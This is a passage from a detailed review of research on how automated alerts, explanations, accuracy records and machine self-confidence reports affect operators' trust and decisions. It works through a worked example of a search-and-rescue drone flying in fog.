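Adding the report's age undid much of this improvement. Wright and colleagues think that the age made the advice ambiguous and that people responded by deferring to the agent. Participants knew that a report was four hours old, for example, but not whether that was too old to rely on. The group shown the age also reported significantly higher trust than the group given only the reason. The reason-only group made the fewest errors but reported the lowest average trust, though the difference in trust between it and the group given no reason could be due to chance.

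In the second experiment, neither the reason nor the report's age significantly affected how often participants accepted wrong advice. They rejected most of the wrong advice even when it came without a reason, perhaps because they could now see the hazards on both routes. But they also rejected far more of the correct advice than participants in the first experiment did. Without a reason, the average route score was 13.2, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment. More information about the surroundings seems to have made people more sceptical of both good and bad advice, although the two groups were recruited separately.

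The second experiment shows that how much a reason helps depends on what the operator already knows. The drone's operator knows very little about a distant patch of heather, so their situation may be closer to the first experiment. But the convoy participants could check the reason against the commander's messages. If the drone reports "human outline beside a rucksack" and sends no photograph, the operator has nothing to check it against.

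*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) studied Daphne, an AI assistant that helps people diagnose spacecraft faults. Each participant completed two sessions of simulated faults. Daphne described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words in one session, and gave numerical likelihoods with detailed justifications in the other. Some faults had a fairly clear diagnosis, and others were much more uncertain.

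Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed explanations improved their performance most in those cases. This is plausible, because a justification adds little when the answer is already clear. But the experiment only compared less detailed explanations with more detailed ones, so it can't show whether either was better than no explanation. The detailed version also differed in both its numbers and its justifications, so the improvement could come from either or both.

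For the drone, these results suggest giving more detail when an alert is uncertain and less when it is clear. Zhou similarly suggests changing the type of alarm as the system's accuracy changes. Neither experiment tested a display that adjusts itself this way, and operators might find one confusing.

### A record of past accuracy

A record of accuracy can help the operator decide how much attention alerts deserve, though it doesn't help them distinguish one alert from another. The same record can be expressed in several ways, and Du, Huang and Yang (2019) found in *Not all information is equal* that the choice matters.

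Their task was very similar to the drone operator's. Sixty university students looked for a person in photographs from simulated drones, with help from an imperfect detector. At the same time, they had to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick. They could see only one task at a time, so checking the photographs meant leaving the joystick task. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and 30% of trials contained a person.

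Each student used a more accurate and a less accurate detector, and saw its record in one of three forms. The results for the less accurate detector were:

| Form of the record | Information shown | Silences left unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 84% | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% of all responses are right | 47% | 10.6 |
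| Hit and correct-rejection rates | The detector gives an alert for 87% of people and stays silent for 69% of empty scenes | 38% | 9.9 |

With the more accurate detector, total scores were 12.2 for each of the first two forms and 11.4 for hit rates. Across both detectors, students who saw either of the first two forms scored significantly higher than those who saw hit rates. The gain came from the joystick task, and accuracy at finding people was almost the same in all three groups, so the first two forms saved students effort but did not help them recognise people.

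Students who saw hit rates also had to estimate how often a person appeared, whereas predictive values already allow for this.

Du and colleagues say the students who were shown predictive values behaved close to optimally, since they left 84% of silences unchecked and 92% of silences were right. This standard is doubtful because nobody knows in advance which 8% of silences are wrong, so checking a random 8% would find only 8% of the missed people. The students' higher scores are better evidence that predictive values helped.

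Trust didn't differ significantly between the three forms. With the less accurate detector, it averaged 53 out of 100 for the first two forms and 59 for hit rates, the form with the lowest scores. Students trusted the more accurate detector more, whichever record they saw. They learned after every trial whether their answer had been right, so they could judge the detector from experience. A drone operator may wait hours to learn whether an alert was true, so might depend more on the written record.

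The rescue team should therefore tell operators that about one alert in six shows a person and that the drone misses about five people in 100, which is more useful than saying only that it "detects 95% of people". The team needs to update the one-in-six figure whenever walkers become rarer or more common.

### When evidence persuades without informing

Evidence helps operators judge an alert only if it tends to look different for true and false alerts. If it looks equally convincing for both, it can increase trust and make operators act more often, but it can't help them choose which alerts to act on.

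Suppose the drone adds the sentence "shape consistent with a person" to all 590 alerts (the figures are again illustrative). The operator may find every alert more convincing, but still only 16% of them are true. Suppose instead that the drone sends photographs, and the operator accepts 90 of the 95 true alerts and 50 of the 495 false ones. Then 64% of the accepted alerts are true.

Presenting the photograph badly could lose most of this benefit. Suppose the drone draws a red box around the object and crops the picture so tightly that the flock of sheep nearby is no longer visible. The operator now accepts 93 true alerts and 300 false ones, so only 24% of the accepted alerts are true. Three more people may be found, but search parties make 250 more pointless journeys. A survey might still show that operators prefer the cropped picture and trust the drone more.

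The report's age in the convoy experiment may have worked similarly. It made the message look more complete, but participants had no rule for using it to tell good advice from bad. Du and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which predictive values improved the total score without increasing trust. Asking operators whether they like an explanation or whether it increases their trust would therefore be a poor way to choose one.

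A better test would give operators a realistic mix of true and false alerts, with and without the proposed evidence. The evidence is informative if it leads operators to accept more true alerts but no more false ones, and mainly persuasive if they accept more of both. The test needs many false alerts, because almost any explanation would look helpful if every alert were true.

### Adding and removing the alert

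An alert can also influence people by drawing attention to something already on the screen. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues asked novices, most of them students, to supervise three or six simulated robots. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its route. Unless the participant redirected it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. The drift was always visible on a map. In half the sessions, an orange warning also appeared beside the robot's name.

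The analysis covered 21 people. When participants supervised six robots, the median number of robots that stopped completely was zero with warnings and two without. Warnings also helped participants redirect drifting robots about two seconds sooner on average. With three robots, participants responded about one second faster with warnings, but the number of stopped robots did not fall significantly. The alerts helped most when people had too much to watch, which suggests that their main benefit was to save people from searching the screen.

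The warnings improved performance but had no reported effect on how capable participants thought the robots were. Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six, perhaps because the same number of errors was spread over more machines. The warnings were always accurate and each session lasted only two and a half minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would start ignoring warnings after many false alarms.

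In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026), remote operators monitored automated vehicles with a display of how likely each one was to need help. When a vehicle stopped, a timer started, and a visual alert appeared after ten seconds. The researchers sometimes removed the alert, which made operators more likely to intervene. They had expected operators to miss vehicles that needed help.

According to the researchers, clear information about the vehicle's state reassured people that they could wait, and without it they felt pressure to act. Operators may also have come to expect the alert and taken its absence as a sign that something was broken. Comparing them with operators who had never seen the alert would help separate these explanations.

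In this case the alert reduced unnecessary action, whereas in the robot experiment it made people act sooner. Both could be improvements, because a supervisor needs to know when to leave a machine alone as well as when to help. A simple display showing that the drone's camera is working and its search is on course might stop a nervous operator from interrupting the flight during a long period without alerts. But the display mustn't suggest that a lack of alerts means the ground is empty.

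### What checking costs under time pressure

Checking evidence takes time away from other work. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, a check took about eight seconds, and participants couldn't order chemicals during it. In the conditions where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they made better decisions about alarms than participants in the first experiment, where checking was impossible, but placed about a fifth fewer orders (an average of 61, compared with 75).

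In the third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less often, but the overall pattern stayed the same. The fourth experiment used the earlier, shorter check but added a third task, which discouraged checking much more than the longer check had. When only one alarm in ten was true, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that condition ignored more than 90%. A team that adds a photograph to every alert but also makes the operator handle the radio and the map may lose much of the benefit.

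The convoy experiments provide less evidence about time pressure, because the simulation paused while participants decided whether to accept a recommendation. They could read the reason without missing anything on the road. On a real search, the drone would keep flying and might send another alert before the operator had finished with the first.

Checking one alert takes the drone operator half a minute, while sending a party to a sheep wastes an hour. If the photograph always settled the question, checking would save time on average whenever more than one alert in 120 was false. Five in six are false, so checking is clearly worthwhile.

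Alerts can arrive faster than the operator can check them. Suppose each drone photographs a new scene every ten seconds. At 590 alerts per 10,000 scenes, one drone produces an alert about every 170 seconds, which leaves the operator plenty of time. Six drones produce one about every 28 seconds, slightly faster than one person can check them, so a backlog grows even if the operator does nothing else.

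Likelihood levels would help here. "Likely" alerts from six drones would arrive about every 92 seconds, so one operator could check them during the flight. The "possible" alerts would either need a second person to check them during the flight or have to wait until the drones landed. Of every 95 people the drones detected, 12 would be in the "possible" group.

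## How can a system tell its operator how far to rely on it?

A photograph can help the search drone's operator judge an alert, but it doesn't show whether the drone is flying in the conditions the reviewer approved it for. If the terrain, light, weather, height and software match those in the safety case, the drone should raise an alert for at least 90 in 100 people in view (an illustrative figure, like all the drone's numbers below). The reviewer spends an afternoon deciding whether to believe this claim, while the operator has about half a minute for each alert and needs to know whether the conditions hold now.

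The operator needs to know only which assumptions may be false at the moment and what that means for the search. Sending the whole safety case wouldn't help, because it was finished long before anyone knew today's weather.

### Algorithmic assurances

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificially intelligent agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. Israelsen and Nisar Ahmed later called these "algorithmic assurances". Designers create some on purpose, such as a message giving the chance of success, while others are incidental, such as a drone's steady flight.

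The ISO/IEC/IEEE standards, by contrast, define assurance as good grounds for confidence. A tight red box around a sheep may raise the operator's trust, so it counts as an algorithmic assurance, but it gives no grounds for believing that a person is there. A useful message has to meet both definitions by changing how far the operator relies on the drone and giving good grounds for the change.

Even accurate information about a system may not change how far people rely on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

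One way to produce such messages is to list the designers' assumptions and check each one while the system operates. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues object in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) that the list can be enormous and that designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. They prefer to predict a mission's results and compare them with what the user wants. Their objection is less serious where a safety argument already lists the assumptions behind its main claims, although checking those would still miss any it omits.

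### Machine self-confidence

Machine self-confidence is a system's calculated estimate of how well it can do a task. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) describes it as a combination of shorthand assessments of where and when the system's methods are likely to break down. Israelsen and colleagues use five factors:

| Factor | Question | Example for the search drone | Stage of development |
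|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | Will the battery last until the drone has covered the area? | Working method |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | Can the route planner cope with a larger moor? | Working method |
| Model and data validity | Does the system's model match what it observes? | Do today's images resemble the training photographs? | Partial methods |
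| Alignment with user intent | Does the task in the software match what the user wants? | Does the route cover the ground the team cares about? | Mostly open |
| Past experience | What do earlier missions suggest? | How did searches of similar ground go? | Mostly open |

To assess solver quality, the software compares the planner with a slower one that engineers trust. Israelsen and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery truck avoiding a motorcycle gang. A planner that looked nine moves ahead did well on a map with 13 junctions. On a map with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did much worse than one that looked 25 ahead. Success on the small map was therefore a poor guide to performance on the larger one.

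The factors also depend on one another. A poor predicted outcome may mean that the task is too hard, or only that the planner ran out of time before finding a good route. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at least the outcome and solver factors together. An overall score could use the worst of the five.

### How the outcome assessment works

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, calculate the outcome assessment in five steps:

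1. The user chooses a result that matters and the minimum acceptable level.
2. The software simulates the mission many times.
3. It adds up the margins of the missions that met the minimum (U), giving one point for just meeting it and one more for each level above.
4. It adds up the shortfalls of the missions that did not (L).
5. It calculates (U − L) / (U + L), which lies between −1 and 1, and converts the score into words. Above 0.5 is "very good", around 0 is "fair" and below −0.5 is "very bad".

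Suppose the rescue team wants the search drone to cover at least eight of ten strips of moorland before its battery runs low. In 25 simulated flights, it covers ten strips five times, eight strips 13 times and seven strips seven times. U is 5 × 3 + 13 × 1 = 28 and L is 7 × 1 = 7, so the score is (28 − 7)/(28 + 7) = 0.6, which is rated "very good".

The drone reached the minimum in 18 of the 25 flights, or 72%. If the seven failed flights had covered only four strips each, L would be 28 and the score would be 0, or "fair", although the chance of reaching the minimum would still be 72%. The score usefully reflects how badly a mission might fail, but an operator could easily mistake it for a probability.

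Conlon and colleagues applied the method to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that had 60 seconds to visit as many as possible of six targets. They ran 25 simulated missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, with these results:

| Question | Calm | Windy |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least 40% of the battery remain? | Very good | Very bad |
| Will the aircraft reach its first target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
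| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The answers are more useful than a single rating because they show which plans the wind affects. But the labels may mislead people here too. In calm air, the remaining battery averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. "Very good" is supposed to mean high certainty, yet if the results followed a bell curve, the chance of having at least 40% of the battery left was only about 70%.

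The simulations took about 47 seconds on a laptop, nearly as long as the mission. This is fast enough before take-off but too slow for an operator who has half a minute to judge an alert. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while its software recalculates. Conlon and colleagues leave updates during flight to later work. They also had no real flights to compare with the predictions, and nobody used the reports to make decisions.

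### Do the reports help people?

The evidence about people comes mainly from ground vehicles. Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the simulated delivery truck, using maps to decide whether to approve or cancel each delivery. The experimenters paid them for successful deliveries and penalised them heavily if the gang caught the truck and lightly for cancelling. Some participants saw an outcome report, some a solver report, some both and some neither.

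Those who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck's software. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the task was difficult and the truck often failed. This is plausible, but the average rise alone can't establish it. A direct test would check whether people trusted the truck more on the deliveries it was likely to complete.

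Later experiments with robots had similar results. One used real hardware, so participants could see the physical consequences of a failure. Another included randomly generated reports for comparison, which is useful because any report could improve people's decisions by making them think harder, whatever its content.

Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that a competence report can help someone decide whether to start a mission. It is less clear whether the report helps with an alert during the mission, because the supervisors made their decisions before the truck left.

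### Displays for people who supervise drones

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies explanations that appear during a mission. The display shows four search drones on a map beside their video feeds. When a drone changes its behaviour, a short label next to it gives the event and the response, for example that the drone is flying lower and slower because of mist. A larger box can add pictures and details of the flight.

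Seventy-eight people recruited online each watched one of five recorded missions, and seven people with drone expertise watched all five. When two events happened at once, 64% of the online participants understood both with short explanations, compared with 48% with detailed ones. With so few people watching each mission, this difference could easily be due to chance. But the participants' most common complaint was that things happened too fast, which supports the result.

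The more worrying result is that people didn't always check what the drones reported. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person, and five of the seven experts accepted the detection. When there was one event, most online participants looked at the video or wanted to, but when there were two, only about 20% looked at both videos. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes. Their experiment can't establish this because every recording included explanations, but it shows that an explanation doesn't reliably prompt people to check.

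They recommend no more than four pieces of information per explanation, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. They did not compare displays with different numbers of items, so the limit is a reasonable starting point but untested. They also suggest leaving out the detailed box when a drone's confidence is high. This saves attention, but it means the operator won't see the pictures in the box when a detector is confident and wrong.

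Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, propose that a drone should ask for help when its vision software becomes unreliable. The software would estimate its own uncertainty and compare the current scene with its training photographs. The drone's response to a possible victim would then depend on both the detection score and these checks:

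- If the score is high and the checks find no problem, the drone starts tracking the person and notifies the operator.
- If the score is high but a check fails, the drone asks the operator for permission to track.
- If the score is moderate, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its task.

In their example, a drone finds a possible victim in snow with a score of 0.43, just above the threshold of 0.4. The training photographs include too little snow, so the operator has to confirm the sighting, reject it or request more pictures. The team had built parts of the system, including software that recognises weather, but had not integrated them or tested the whole system.

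These rules have a gap because they apply only after the detector has found something. If snow lowers the score for a real person below every threshold, the operator gets neither an alert nor a warning about the snow. When several drones need help at once, Abraham and colleagues would let some of them use their own best judgement until the operator is free, even though the checks have just shown that judgement to be unreliable.

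Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, consider operators who protect places such as airports from other people's drones. These operators may have only a few tens of seconds to identify a drone and respond. For every high-priority alert, the paper recommends a compact "evidence bundle" containing a map, a recent camera image, any radio identification and a short history of the track. It also recommends that the main screen show how uncertain and how old the data are, and always display wind and visibility near the map.

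These recommendations draw on observations from trials of several companies' systems. Doroftei and colleagues report that evidence bundles led to quicker and more confident verification, but they give no figures and describe no controlled comparison. Their proposed performance measures focus on speed, false alarms and how well the display handles many tracks. None directly measures whether the operator made the right decision, so a display that encouraged people to accept alerts without checking them could score well.

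Their advice about data age seems to conflict with the convoy experiment, in which people shown a report's age couldn't tell whether it was too old to rely on and accepted more wrong advice. Doroftei and colleagues suggest fading a track's colour as its data become stale, which gives the operator a judgement of how stale the data are as well as their age. This might avoid the problem, but it would need testing.

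| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Competence report before a ground vehicle sets out | Experiments in which people made better decisions |
| Competence report for an aircraft | Simulated missions, with no users |
| Short explanations beside each drone | Recorded missions, with no group that saw no explanations |
| Requests for help in unfamiliar conditions | Partly built, but not tested as a whole |
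| Evidence bundles, data age and weather on the main screen | Observations from trials, without published figures |

### One alert in fog

Suppose the search drone is flying at 40 metres over open moorland on a July afternoon, running detector version 3.2. Fog then reduces visibility over the search area to 200 metres. A few minutes later, the detector reports a possible person beside a stream.

How far the operator can rely on an alert depends on the claim that about one alert in six shows a person. The operator's belief that the rest of the ground is probably empty depends on the 90% detection rate in Goal 1. Both figures assume that the detector performs as it did in tests, and none of the trial flights took place in fog.

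The software has to check the written limits of the operating domain and also compare the current visibility with the range recorded in the trials. The first check alone would not reveal the problem, because the flight still meets every condition in Context 1, which was written without fog in mind.

Fog could change both figures considerably. If it lowered the detection rate from 95% to 60% and raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%, the share of true alerts would fall from 16% to 7% and the drone would miss 40 of every 100 people. But nobody has measured these rates in fog, so the screen should remove the "one in six" figure and not replace it with a guess.

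A reasonable alert would contain four pieces of information:

- the whole photograph, marked "taken 8 seconds ago";
- a label on the map, "Possible person: drone circling";
- a warning, "Fog: detector not tested in these conditions";
- an instruction, "Search this ground again, even if this alert is false".

Beneath them, the operator would have buttons to request closer pictures, send a party or reject the alert. The screen should leave out the detector's score, because a score of 0.9 looks reassuring but may mean little in fog. It doesn't need to show Goal 1 either. The drone can log the link to the safety case for the developer to use when updating confidence in the claim.

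If the operator requests a closer picture and sees a sheep, they can dismiss the alert, but the detector may still have missed somebody 100 metres away. The map should therefore mark all the ground the drone has covered since the fog arrived, including areas with no alerts. This may be the most important part of the display, because the operator gets no photograph to check when the detector misses a walker.

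This design combines several of the proposals above, and nobody has tested the combination. A suitable test would give operators simulated searches in clear air and in fog, with and without the warning. The warning works if operators search foggy ground again and continue to rely on the drone in clear air. If they rely on the drone less in both conditions, the warning has only lowered their trust in it.

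### When the report itself is wrong

A system outside its operating domain may also misjudge its competence. If the drone's simulator assumes clear air, the outcome assessment will stay at "very good" however thick the fog becomes. Abraham and colleagues warn that a detector can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions and still give a high score. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes.

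Their framework provides some protection. People outside the system set the standard for success, so the software can't lower it, and a poor score for model validity casts doubt on a good predicted outcome. But the scores still come largely from the system's own model of the task, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

Developers can test the predictions against real results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Suppose the drone's software predicts a 90% chance of success for each of ten searches. If nine succeed, the Brier score is (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. If only five succeed, it is 0.41, which is worse. A drone that predicts a 10% chance for each search and succeeds once in ten also scores 0.09. It searches poorly, but its predictions are accurate enough for the team to know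 not to use it.

A good Brier score in clear weather doesn't show that the report will be accurate in fog. The report therefore needs its own confidence argument. Four requirements from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, would be a good basis for one. Applied to the drone, they become four questions:

- Coverage: does the report take account of everything that affects detection, including fog?
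- Correctness: does the developer know how much each condition matters?
- Fidelity: do the predictions match the results?
- Reliability: does the drone maintain the level of performance it reports?

To test the fog warning, the developer could fly the drone in fog on purpose. If the warning appeared on 60 of 60 flights, the 3/p rule would give 95% confidence that it would fail to appear on fewer than 5% of flights in fog. A separate visibility sensor would strengthen the argument, because it wouldn't depend on the photographs used to train the detector. The developer would also need to test the warning in clear air. Suppose 10 of the team's 200 flights a year meet untested conditions, and the warning appears on all 10 but also on 10% of the other 190. Only 10 of the 29 warnings would be justified, and operators might learn to ignore them.

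Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. The developer can add fog to the list once somebody thinks of it, but smoke from a heather fire or a scratched lens could cause the same trouble without triggering any warning. A rule against treating ground as clear just because the drone found nobody there would also limit the harm from a missing warning.
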